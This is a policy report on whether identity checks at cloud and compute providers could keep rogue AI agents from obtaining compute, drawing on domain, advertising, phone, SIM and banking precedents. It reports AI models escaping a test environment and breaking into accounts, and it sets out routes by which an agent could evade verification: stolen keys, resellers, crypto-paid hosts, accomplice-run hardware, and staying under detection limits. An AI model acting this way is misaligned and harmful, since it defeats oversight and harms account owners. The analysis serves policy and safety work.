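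New spam registrations under .cn almost disappeared within days. For about six weeks, spammers kept using the .cn names they already owned, then switched to Russia's .ru within a week in late January. By then they were registering .ru names about as fast as they had once registered .cn names, and the total volume of spam had not changed.

It isn't clear how much of the effect came from the identity check, because the price rose about seventyfold too. According to the law firm Orrick's *China Strengthening Domain Name Registration* (2010), CNNIC also enforced its rule by ordering a major registrar to stop selling .cn names, because the registrar had not checked customers' details closely enough, and by shutting down an agent that had helped applicants enter false details.

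Russia followed on 1 April 2010 by requiring a copy of a passport or company papers (Krebs on Security, 2010). The rule doesn't seem to have driven the spammers out. eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reported that in August, a third of the distinct domains the security company M86 saw in spam were still .ru names. The two countries asked for similar documents, so the difference in results may have come from price or enforcement.

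### Web shops in Denmark

Denmark's results have lasted longer. In November 2017 DIFO, which is responsible for the .dk domain, found 3,075 web shops that were probably scams, or 6.73% of all active .dk shops. It tightened identity checks on Danish and foreign customers, and by March 2018 the number had fallen to 475. After further checks on foreign customers, only about 50 remained, or 0.12% of shops, according to DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

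Unlike CNNIC, the Danish registry also deleted domain names that were already in use if the customer didn't reply or sent documents that failed the check (DIFO, *Increase trust*, 2018). One count of deletions includes only four customers with rejected documents, which suggests that most scammers gave up without trying to forge anything.

A new Danish customer now has 30 days to confirm their identity with MitID, the national electronic ID, before the registry suspends their domain name, according to Punktum dk's *Data and ID verification of registrants*. Foreigners go through a separate process. A cloud provider with the same grace period would give an agent a month of compute before checking the customer's identity.

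The registry also watches for misuse after sign-up. In 2025 it contacted 953 customers about misuse, and according to Punktum dk's *dk a secure domain*, the abuse then stopped or the site soon closed. Punktum dk also reports that only seven of the more than 3,500 domains on Danish blocking lists were .dk names. The registry can suspend a .dk name directly, so there is less need to block one, which makes the low count less impressive. The lists also show that many suspect sites remain under other endings, and nobody appears to have tracked how many of the 3,000 closed shops reopened there.

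### Advertisers in Taiwan

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did measure where abuse went. In 2024 Taiwan told large platforms to verify all their advertisers. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on internal documents, reports that Meta expected a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

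In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan's government reported falls of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation over a year. But the government had also begun scanning ads with AI and collecting reports from the public, so verification wasn't the only cause. Verified advertisers still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones.

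When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often in other countries, without the scammers doing anything. Meta's staff concluded that verifying advertisers in only some countries would mostly move the fraud to others.

### Phone numbers

The large cloud providers and many other services send a code to each new customer's phone. These codes are supposed to make fake accounts expensive, since each account needs a working number. In *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues studied how well this worked at Google. Over ten months they bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from black-market sellers, and they examined another 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse.

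Sellers charged $85 to $500 per thousand phone-verified Google accounts, according to the study's slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*. Accounts at two other email services cost $5 to $8 per thousand. The phone check therefore raised the price at least tenfold, but a fake account still cost no more than 50 cents. Google disabled 68% of the first batch within a month.

During the study the price of accounts fell by 30% to 40%, probably because sellers had found a cheap supply of internet phone numbers. In January Google blocked some of these numbers and limited others to a single use, and the price returned to its earlier level. When the researchers bought another batch of accounts in April, the share from the carrier that sellers had used most had fallen from 80% to 12%. Google had raised the price, but the sellers had found other carriers and continued to sell accounts.

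#### Registering SIM cards

Governments can also require identification from anyone who gets a SIM card. *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016), by the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, found no empirical evidence that this directly reduces crime, and GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* still takes that position. GSMA's members have a reason to be sceptical, since they would have to do the checking. Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration* reports that Mexico introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

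Singapore limited each customer to three prepaid SIM cards from 2015, but set no limit on postpaid cards until April 2024 (The Star, 2026, *Customers allowed to register only 10 postpaid SIM cards across all telcos*). The number of local lines involved in scams and other cybercrime rose from 5,867 in 2021 to 23,519 in 2023 (Sun, 2024, *Tougher laws proposed to curb criminal misuse of SIM cards*).

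Mules helped to supply such lines. Singapore Police Force's *18 persons arrested and six to be charged for suspected involvement* (2025) describes people who registered between 38 and 66 cards each and sold them to criminals for S$10 to S$20 per card. At those rates, a mule would earn between S$380 and S$1,320. Mules could sell compute accounts in the same way if a provider didn't limit accounts per person.

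Singapore's parliament passed a law against misusing SIM cards in April 2024, and the authorities disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related lines in 2025. MDDI (2026), the country's digital ministry, credited the new measures with a 65% fall that year in scams that started with a text message and a 19% fall in those that started with a call. But scams of all kinds fell by 27.6%, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026), so call scams fell by less than scams overall. The fall in text scams is better evidence that the measures worked, although we can't tell from the figures which one did. A limit of ten postpaid SIM cards per person across all phone companies took effect in February 2026, too late to explain either fall.

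### What a fake verification costs

A team at the University of Cambridge tracks the price of a phone number that can receive one verification code. The team found 17 sellers and chose several of the largest for its price index, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. According to the index's *Methodology*, a script collects prices and stock levels through the interfaces sellers provide to customers. The index averages the prices, giving more weight to sellers with more stock. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the team's paper in *Science*, reports that the index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

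The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last two columns show how much each would add to the cost of a small agent copy that spends $12 a day on compute, if it needed one new verification per account:

| Country of the phone number | Average price | Added cost if an account lasts ten days | Added cost if it lasts one day |
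|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 4% | 41% |
| Australia | $3.24 | 3% | 27% |
| United States | $0.26 | 0.2% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards as well as photo ID rules. Even if the ID rules explained the whole difference, they would add less than $5 per account, which would matter only if providers closed accounts within a few days.

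List prices somewhat understate the true cost. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the first seller gave no refunds, each working account would cost nearly five times the list price.

A buyer can also avoid countries with strict rules. Facebook users can't see which country's number verified an account, so a buyer can use a cheap foreign number. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show the number, and verifying one costs about $1 on average, compared with 8 cents for Meta. In the month before national elections, the local price of verification rose by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but not for Facebook or Instagram. Japan's rules therefore protect a service best if it accepts only Japanese numbers. The index also tracks Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. Providers like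 these could ask for a phone number from the same country as the customer's payment card.

Russia banned third-party registration of accounts, and by September 2025 the sellers had suspended verifications using Russian numbers. The sellers based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

### Hosting in India

India's rule is the closest precedent because it applies to cloud providers, data centres and providers of virtual private servers. It also covers providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another server to hide where it comes from. In April 2022 the government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In (2022), ordered all of them to keep each customer's validated name and other details for at least five years after the customer leaves. The details include addresses, contact numbers, the purpose of the service and who owns the customer, according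 to *Analyzing the new CERT-In directions* by the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan. The firm noted that the order gave no method for validating the details and left unclear whether it applied to foreign providers without servers in India.

Companies asked for more time, and CERT-In postponed the validation requirement until 25 September 2022. Companies that disobey risk up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time) or both, according to The Quint.

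Several VPN companies avoided the rule by removing their servers from India. ExpressVPN announced in early June that it was doing so, according to The Hacker News' *ExpressVPN Removes Servers in India After Refusing to Comply with Government Order* (2022). Its customers could continue much as before, because it gave them Indian internet addresses from machines in Singapore and Britain. TechRadar's *India weighs stricter VPN regulations to stop users from bypassing internet blocks* reports that NordVPN, Surfshark and Proton VPN also removed their servers, and that officials now admit the rule was unsuccessful.

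VPN use in India has grown since then, according to *Will VPNs Be Banned In India* (Vatsa, 2026). The government is now planning a law that would require VPN companies to set up a local presence and appoint staff to deal with officials, according to *India plans big move against VPN web privacy tools* (Vision IAS, 2026).

VPN companies have more reason to leave India than typical hosts do, because they sell privacy and keeping customer records would damage their product. A cloud company that owns a data centre also can't leave as easily. There appear to be no public figures on how many Indian hosts validate their customers, or on whether criminals now rent fewer Indian servers. India's experience therefore shows that some providers will move to avoid a verification rule, but not how the rule affects customers of those that stay.

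### Why some falls lasted

The measured drop in abuse where verification was introduced ranged from at most 29% for verification alone in Meta's tests to 98% for Danish scam shops. In the cases where someone tracked the abuse, it moved elsewhere quickly. Spammers took about a month to rebuild their .cn business under .ru, and Meta's software redirected ads automatically.

The strongest local results came where one organisation controlled a whole domain ending. Every seller of .cn or .dk names had to follow the registry's rules, and CNNIC, the .cn registry, could punish registrars that ignored them. Compute has no equivalent of a registry. A national regulator could require every provider in its country to verify customers, but while a shop selling to Danes benefits from a .dk address, an agent has little reason to care which country its server is in.

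Results also depended on how registries treated existing customers. Spammers could use up the .cn names they already had, while the Danish registry deleted names whose owners failed the check. If a rule for compute applied only to new accounts, an agent could keep running on its existing accounts or open extra ones before the rule took effect.

Closing accounts can hurt abusers more than refusing new ones, as Liu and colleagues found in a second case. In September 2010 the large registrar eNom agreed to act against illegal online pharmacies. By late January it had suspended 825 of the 1,223 pharmacy names it had sold in the researchers' sample, and owners had moved 151 to other registrars. Most owners therefore lost names they had paid for. But eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy names in the sample, and most of the suspensions came three months after the agreement. An earlier study of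 one spam network found that its domains stayed in use for less than six days on average, so a spammer could often finish with a name before eNom acted.

Displacement also depends on spare supply. Another domain name is always available, and a small copy of an agent would also have many hosts to choose from. A large copy would find it harder to move because the servers it needs are scarce.

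## Could an agent get computing power without a verified account?

Identity checks happen when a customer applies for an account, so they do nothing against an agent that never applies. Such an agent could use somebody else's account, buy access from a reseller, rent from a provider that doesn't verify its customers, or run on hardware somebody has bought. Stricter checks would probably lead more agents to use these routes, just as they raise demand for mules, who open accounts for others.

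### Other people's accounts

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* reports that they ran code through a service that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to anyone. OpenAI (2026) found that they had also used login details exposed online to enter four accounts on other services. All of these accounts already had owners, so the providers had no reason to check the agents' identity.

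Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that the escape began around 9 July and that OpenAI did not connect it to its own testing until the weekend of 18 July. The incident is only indirect evidence about replication because, as Dean Ball points out in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the agents never copied their weights or looked for replacement compute. They kept running on OpenAI's machines, where staff could have switched them off.

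There are better figures on theft by humans. Thieves often steal API keys, which are strings of characters that let a program use an account without logging in. Anyone who has the key can send requests to a commercial model, and the account's owner gets the bill.

METR lost a key this way in March (METR, 2026). The attackers used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits. That is about $29,000 a day, enough to rent 28 servers with eight H200 chips each at Runpod's price. METR's staff were slow to notice because their own tests use a lot of tokens and often produce odd errors. METR also received no bill, because the model's developer had provided the credits for free, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

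A victim who pays for the stolen computing power may discover the theft sooner. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose monthly bill rose from $180 to $82,000 after two days of misuse. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves used exposed keys within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them.

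In another case, attackers sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, according to CrowdStrike figures in Shivam (2026), *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. That rate would support nearly 100,000 copies of an agent if each copy sent one request a minute, but only until somebody cancelled the key.

Victims and security companies chose to publicise these cases, so they are probably larger than most. All of these thieves also spent quickly. A small copy that used $10 a day might last longer, because the owner of a busy account would see only a slightly higher bill.

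Stolen access is plentiful. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, analysed a single leak of data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The leak contained thousands of working login sessions for technology and AI services and dozens of working API keys, very roughly one per hundred machines. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security.

Account owners and providers could do the most to close this route. Unit 42 and Kirk recommend spending limits and keys that work only from the owner's network. Unit 42 notes that many providers don't limit usage because they don't want to interrupt customers whose needs are hard to predict. A default limit would catch intruders who spend quickly. Verifying customers more carefully would not help, since the real customer has already passed the check.

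### Resold access

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI laboratories got access to Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude, aiming to train their own models on its answers. They went through resellers that spread customers' requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

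That is about 670 exchanges per account. An agent that sent one request a minute would make 1,440 a day, so the average account carried less than half a day's requests for one agent. All 16 million exchanges would have kept about 370 copies of it running for a month. The networks could handle more than that, because they also carried other customers' requests.

An agent that buys from a reseller does not go through the model developer's identity check. Kirk found resellers that took cryptocurrency and charged 70% to 90% less than the standard price. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports similar discounts from an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Verification therefore does not raise costs for these buyers, who pay less than honest customers do.

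But some resellers secretly provide a weaker model than they advertise, and some store customers' messages and sell them as training data. An agent that depended on a strong model might fail without knowing why. If the agent consisted only of instructions and memory, the reseller could end up with a full copy of it.

#### Where resellers get their accounts

Some resellers use stolen keys, and others collect free credits. One reseller that Kirk investigated had nearly 900 active users and relied on the $100 credits that Amazon Web Services gives to new customers. Each credit is worth nearly 400 times the price of a fake American phone verification, which is 26 cents according to the Cambridge index, so a phone check alone will not deter resellers who collect the credits.

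Better onboarding checks would help here, because a reseller that relies on free credits needs a constant supply of new accounts. Some attempts to create these accounts are also easy to spot. At one AI video company that offered free trials, Kirk's team recorded more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses, or over 400 per address.

Model sellers can also make reselling unprofitable. According to gogoduck912, the pseudonymous author of an analysis of these resellers, about half of them relied on $200 monthly subscriptions, reselling access that would have cost thousands of dollars at the normal price per token. When the model seller closed that price gap, this part of the market collapsed within a week.

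Banning accounts one at a time works less well because the rest of the network keeps running, so Anthropic looked for accounts with shared payment methods, matching internet addresses or coordinated timing. It passed its findings to other laboratories and cloud providers. It caught one of the three campaigns while that campaign was still running. It also tightened verification for the special programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which the fraudsters had exploited most often.

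Lawful resellers have grown quickly too. According to gogoduck912, annual revenue at OpenRouter, the largest, rose from $10 million in October 2025 to $50 million in early 2026. A reseller like this has its own contract with the model's maker, and the maker then has to rely on whatever checks the reseller makes.

### Providers that ask no questions

Besides the small hosts and marketplaces that require only a prepaid balance, some services sell computing power for cryptocurrency and have no accounts. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) uses the term "permissionless compute" for processing power that anyone, including software, can buy without an account or a company. Some services already sell open-weight models' answers this way.

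A few businesses even design their products for agents. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes a marketplace called Conway Cloud that rents out servers and access to models. It takes payment in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, and does not require a human to register. Conway also publishes a template for an agent that monitors its own wallet, cuts its spending when the balance is low and stops when the money runs out. A business like this has chosen not to verify its customers and would do so only if forced to.

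People disagree about how much independence this gives an agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that use their earnings to rent new machines and treat each host as disposable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval but does not free it from human control, because whoever operates the servers can still shut them down. Both points hold, since a shutdown stops one copy of an agent but does little to reduce the number of copies if another host will accept the same payment soon after.

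How long an agent could keep running on such a host depends mainly on whether anyone complains. If the host ignores complaints, the data centre that houses its machines could disconnect them. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can also freeze the money in a particular wallet.

#### How much unverified supply is there?

No sound estimate exists of how much computing power an agent could get without a verified account, although researchers have a fair idea of the world's total. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's AI compute is equivalent to about 20 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

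The other 29% is a poor estimate of how much computing power is available without verification. It includes specialist clouds, Chinese companies, research laboratories and businesses that use their own machines, and many of these owners don't rent to strangers. Epoch AI has no complete breakdown. The 29% also leaves out chips that an unverified customer can get from a large cloud through a reseller.

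Figures for individual marketplaces are much smaller. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a study of a cryptocurrency that people mine on graphics cards, reports about 2,000 cheaper machines on Vast.ai. Customers were renting about 57% of them before the mining took off and 94% afterwards, so the number of idle machines fell from about 860 to about 120. The median price rose by 38%. An agent that wanted to add hundreds of small copies there would have had to outbid the miners. Many cards in this price range have 12 or 16 gigabytes of memory, less than an RTX 3090.

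Networks that pool many owners' machines advertise far more. Aethir's *AI Inference in 2026* lists 430,000 "GPU containers" in 94 countries. But BlockEden.xyz (2026) puts Aethir's revenue at nearly $40 million a quarter in 2025, or about $1 per container per day. A single H200 chip rents for more than $100 a day, so most of the containers must be idle or much smaller than a full chip. Aethir also sells largely to businesses, and may know who many of them are.

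The table compares these figures with the world total. It compares revenue with the world's yearly spending on AI infrastructure, which Epoch AI put at nearly $1 trillion.

| Measure | Share of the world total |
|---|---|
| All compute outside the five largest owners | 29% |
| Aethir's containers, if each equalled an H100 | 2% |
| Aethir's yearly revenue | 0.02% |
| Cheaper machines on Vast.ai, if each equalled an H100 | 0.01% |

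None of these rows measures unverified supply. They leave out most small hosts, and the revenue row compares rent with the cost of building. The evidence is consistent with an unverified share anywhere from a few hundredths of a percent to a few percent. The world total also leaves out home gaming cards, some of which can run a small copy.

The chip shortage has extended beyond large servers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by early 2026, every type of chip available to rent without a long contract had sold out, and customers kept the ones they had even as prices rose. The shortage keeps agents out too, but it would stop doing so if demand fell or supply caught up.

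### Buying the hardware

Used hardware can be very cheap. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a model with 70 billion parameters on second-hand graphics cards that cost $60 each. At Runpod's price, $60 would rent one RTX 3090 for five days. For new equipment, the same paper gives a price of $600,000 for a complete server with eight B200 chips, which would cover nine to twelve months' rent at late-2026 prices. Buying one would make sense only for an agent with a lot of money and confidence about the coming year.

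Somebody also has to take delivery of a machine, plug it in and fix it when it breaks. An RTX 3090 would fit in a spare room and draws about 350 watts, which would cost roughly $1.50 a day at American household electricity prices. A server with eight H200s draws around 10 kilowatts, more than ordinary household sockets can supply, and would normally need a data centre. The agent would therefore depend on an accomplice, or on a business that houses other people's machines and could ask who owns them.

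Once the hardware is running, there is no account for a compute provider to close, so it could stay in use for years. The accomplice faces much the same risk as the Americans who kept laptops for North Korean workers, and police could seize the machine if they found it. But investigators found Christina Chapman's laptop farm because an employer complained, and a privately owned server has no employer or host to notice anything odd.

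There is no realistic way to track who owns second-hand gaming cards, but manufacturers and distributors could more easily keep track of new data-centre chips. NVIDIA's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, so a regulator could cover about half of those sales by watching them. The other half goes to many more buyers. Smugglers also still get these chips into China despite export controls, in large enough numbers that Epoch AI estimates them separately.

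### Could authorities cut agents off?

Some AI safety researchers think it would be very hard to keep agents away from chips. Untracked chips are already spread around the world, many hosts ask customers for almost no identifying information, and people can buy graphics cards in shops. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. Ball adds that a group of agents spread across dozens of cloud providers would be extremely difficult to dismantle.

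Other researchers reply that authorities could still shut agents out of most of the compute supply. It may be hard to stop an agent from stealing money, but buying large amounts of compute with it leaves traces, and the more copies an agent runs, the easier it is to find. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents register before they can deal with other businesses. Each business that refused unregistered agents would leave them fewer resources. The paper concedes that unregistered agents would keep multiplying in the meantime, and therefore recommends starting registration before agents are widely used.

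These claims are compatible, because one is about the share of compute that agents could get and the other is about whether they could get any. Suppose authorities denied agents 99.9% of the world's AI compute. The remaining 0.1% would equal about 20,000 H100s, or 2,500 servers with eight chips each, and every server could run several agents at once. That is far too little to compete with a leading AI laboratory, but it is enough to run thousands of agents, so they would not have been stopped. Renting all of it would cost about $2.5 million a day at Runpod's H200 price, so the agents might run out of money while some hosts were still willing to rent to them.

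How much leftover compute is tolerable remains in dispute, as does whether it would become more or less useful over time. If manufacturers tracked new chips carefully, untracked chips would make up a smaller share of the total each year. But small models keep improving, so agents might do more each year even with a shrinking share. The RTX 3090, which went on sale in 2020, can now run a 74-billion-parameter model.

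Ball also thinks it would be a mistake to refuse service to every agent without a human owner, because crime would be the only option left to those agents. Ball would give agents permanent identifiers and let the law-abiding ones buy services, but would still rule out anonymous access to large-scale compute. The risk of pushing agents into crime is plausible for small copies, since an agent that cannot rent a $12 server might use a stolen key instead and leave a stranger with the bill. The risk is less serious for large copies because an unexplained $1,000 a day would stand out on most customers' bills, although METR took three weeks to notice far more.

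## What would verification cost, and who would pay?

Verification costs money whether or not it catches any agents, and honest customers bear part of the cost. Banks have the longest record of verification costs, though they do much more to check each customer than a cloud host would.

### What banks spend

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated the direct compliance costs of 11 American banks and credit unions in 2018 for its 2020 report *Anti-money laundering*. The costs ranged from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at a very large bank. The estimates include staff, software and outside contractors, but not office space or fines. On average, verifying and vetting customers accounted for 29% of the costs, and reporting to the authorities accounted for another 28%.

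*GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (ABA Banking Journal, 2020) reports that 11 financial institutions spent between 0.4% and 2.4% of their operating expenses on anti-money-laundering compliance. The three smallest spent about 2%, and the three largest about 0.6%. The sample is too small to represent the whole industry.

Small institutions pay relatively more because some costs hardly depend on the number of customers. Every bank has to write a compliance programme, train its staff and have the programme independently tested. The two smallest credit unions opened at most 200 accounts each that year, so their compliance spending came to at least $70 per new account. One very large bank opened more than 500,000 accounts and spent at most $21 million, or no more than $42 per new account. This comparison is rough because much of the spending covers existing customers.

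The onboarding check doesn't follow that pattern. It cost an average of $15 per new account, but $7 or $8 at the smallest credit unions and $44 at the largest bank. Checking a business account took staff more than an hour, and a personal one about half an hour, so the mix of customers explains part of the difference.

Newer figures come mostly from industry. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites a 2024 survey that put AML compliance costs above $60 billion a year. This is probably the study by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools and estimated $61 billion for the United States and Canada. In a survey by the American Fintech Council and the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards, whose members would benefit from lighter rules, nearly 40% of firms spent more than $1 million a year on compliance staff. According to Orrick (2026), the Treasury was planning its own survey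 in May 2026, but only as a pilot among money services businesses.

American regulators are now trying to reduce this burden. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposals to focus enforcement on serious failures and let minor ones go. These proposals would loosen the checks at banks while Microsoft is asking for similar ones at cloud providers.

### The government's estimate for the cloud

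In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department assumed that checking a customer would take an employee 20 minutes and cost $39, and that developing a customer identification programme would take 80 hours and cost $9,440. It estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

The range is so wide mainly because the Department didn't know how many firms the rule would cover. The low estimate is based on 25 cloud providers. The high one also includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't rent out servers. The Department said in the same Federal Register notice that it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

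The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for hosting, cloud and domain companies, thought the estimate far too low. One of its members calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and over $1 million to set up a programme, more than 100 times the Department's figure. The coalition also cited a survey by Fenergo, which sells verification software to banks. In that survey, a single customer review cost banks $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days.

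Fenergo's figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking customers who rent servers. Nearly all the banks in its survey had at least 500 people working on customer checks, but most handled only 2,000 to 4,000 checks a month, which suggests long investigations of corporate clients. The banks in GAO's study spent $15 on an average new account, so the Department's estimate of $39 may even be too high.

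The coalition's argument about the number of customers is stronger. The Department assumed each firm would open only 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking. Amazon Web Services alone has millions of customers, and providers might have to check Americans too to find out who is foreign. Checking ten million sign-ups at $39 each would cost $390 million, more than twice the Department's highest total.

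The $1 million figure for set-up comes from one unnamed company in a group that opposed the rule. A small host could probably pay much less by buying a ready-made check or, as the rule would have allowed, adopting another provider's programme. But any fixed cost is higher per customer for a firm with fewer customers. A million dollars works out to $200 each for 5,000 customers and 20 cents each for five million.

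### One check compared with one account

Automated checks cost much less than staff time. Stripe, a payments company, has charged $1.50 to check an identity document and compare it with a selfie. The table shows how long a customer would have to rent compute, at Runpod's late-2026 prices, before the rent equalled the cost of one check:

| Check | Cost | Small copy ($12 a day) | Large copy ($1,016 a day) |
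|---|---|---|---|
| Automated document and selfie check | $1.50 | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| Average new bank account in GAO's study | $15 | 30 hours | 21 minutes |
| Commerce Department's estimate | $39 | 3 days | 55 minutes |
| Cheapest bank review in Fenergo's survey | $500 | 6 weeks | 12 hours |

A provider keeps only part of the rent as profit. Assuming it keeps 20%, each of these times would be five times as long. A $39 check on a small account would then take 16 days to pay for itself, and an automated one about 15 hours. The cost hardly matters for a large account, but even with an automated check, the provider would lose money on a student who rents a graphics card for an hour and never comes back.

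### About a hundred flags for every agent

Suppose 10 million customers sign up and 1,000 of them are agents. A check that catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag 990 agents and 99,990 honest customers. Only about one flagged customer in a hundred would be an agent, even though the check is accurate, because honest customers outnumber agents by about 10,000 to one.

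Banks also review many alerts for each report they file. Napier AI, which sells monitoring software, cites a community bank in GAO's study that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Sixty led to an investigation and nine to a suspicious activity report, or about one report for every 780 alerts.

A provider could check the flagged customers again. If the second check were just as accurate and its errors were independent, it would still flag about 980 agents and 1,000 honest customers, so about half the flags would be correct. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, since a worn passport that fails one check may well fail the next.

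Providers could also check fewer accounts. The table compares checking every account with checking only 100,000 large or unusual ones, 1% of the total. It assumes that each check costs $1.50 and that staff then spend $39 on each flag and always reach the right answer.

| Accounts checked | Agents among them | Agents caught | Honest customers flagged | Flags that are right | Cost per agent caught |
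|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 1,000 | 990 | 99,990 | 1% | $19,100 |
| 100,000, well chosen | 500 | 495 | 995 | 33% | $420 |
| 100,000, poorly chosen | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% | $1,950 |

Checking only these large accounts spares 99% of the honest customers who would otherwise be flagged, but it misses between 505 and 901 agents. The numbers of agents in the selected groups are invented. An agent renting eight H200s would probably be among the large accounts, while one using a $12 graphics card might look like any of thousands of hobbyists. If agents learned the limit, they would have a reason to stay below it.

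Checking everyone would cost about $1.89 per sign-up, which most providers could afford. The greater burden would fall on the 99,990 honest people who would have to prove their identity again or lose access. With the combination of document and liveness checks that rejected about 5% of honest applicants, that number would rise to about 500,000.

### Customers who lose access

Investigating a flag costs $39, more than a small customer pays in three days' rent, so a provider may find it cheaper to turn the customer away. Banks have often done this to whole groups of customers. In GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), 40 of 86 banks that served money transmitters said they had closed at least one money transmitter's account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. GAO also estimated from a survey that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering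 risk.

The problem persists. Banks told GAO that AML costs were a major barrier to serving cannabis businesses (Sanneh, 2026, *Compliance burden key barrier to cannabis banking, GAO finds*). A cloud provider could similarly refuse everyone from certain countries, or everyone who pays in cryptocurrency. That would keep out some agents, but most of the customers refused would be honest.

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, which would prevent them from passing an identity check. Few of them are likely to rent servers, so the number who would lose access to compute is much smaller, but nobody seems to have estimated it. Refugees with expired papers and people whose documents a foreign system can't read may be more likely to have trouble with verification.

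Defenders of the proposed rule thought its costs were manageable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, urged the Department to go ahead with identity checks and refine them with providers to keep costs down. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) noted that officials could call the rules narrowly targeted, because at first the rules would affect only a handful of foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. That description fit the reports on large training runs but not the identity checks, which covered foreign customers of any size.

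### Stored documents and lost anonymity

A provider that collects passports becomes a target for thieves. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, objected that the rule would make providers keep foreign customers' details for two years after those customers left. Providers would probably also keep copies of the documents they checked for Americans, as proof for auditors.

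Identity documents collected for verification can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers who had compromised a supplier might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to prove their age. Leaks like this help supply the stolen identities that an agent could use to pass verification at a cloud provider.

The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted providers to destroy Americans' documents promptly after checking them. That would reduce the harm from a leak but make it harder to find other accounts opened with the same document. A provider could still detect reuse by keeping a coded version of the document number instead of the image.

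Governments can also demand stored data. The Global Network Initiative warned of such demands, and of harm to civil society groups and marginalised people, in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was particularly worried about people under repressive governments who depend on private communication services. A security researcher investigating a criminal group might also have good reason not to give their name to an unfamiliar host.

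Most customers pay by card, so they are not anonymous, and a check mainly adds a passport image and a photo of their face to what the provider already holds. Somebody who pays in cryptocurrency to avoid being identified would lose much more. Exempting small accounts would preserve anonymity for most dissidents, who need little compute, but it would do the same for small copies of an agent unless the provider could distinguish them from dissidents by their behaviour.

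### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Many critics wanted providers to spend the money on detecting abuse instead. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, argued that the rule would hinder companies' own work against abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) saw drawbacks in identity checks and more promise in the rule's alternative, an approved programme to deter abuse. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. The committee also expected the checks to expand the market for stolen identities, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out.

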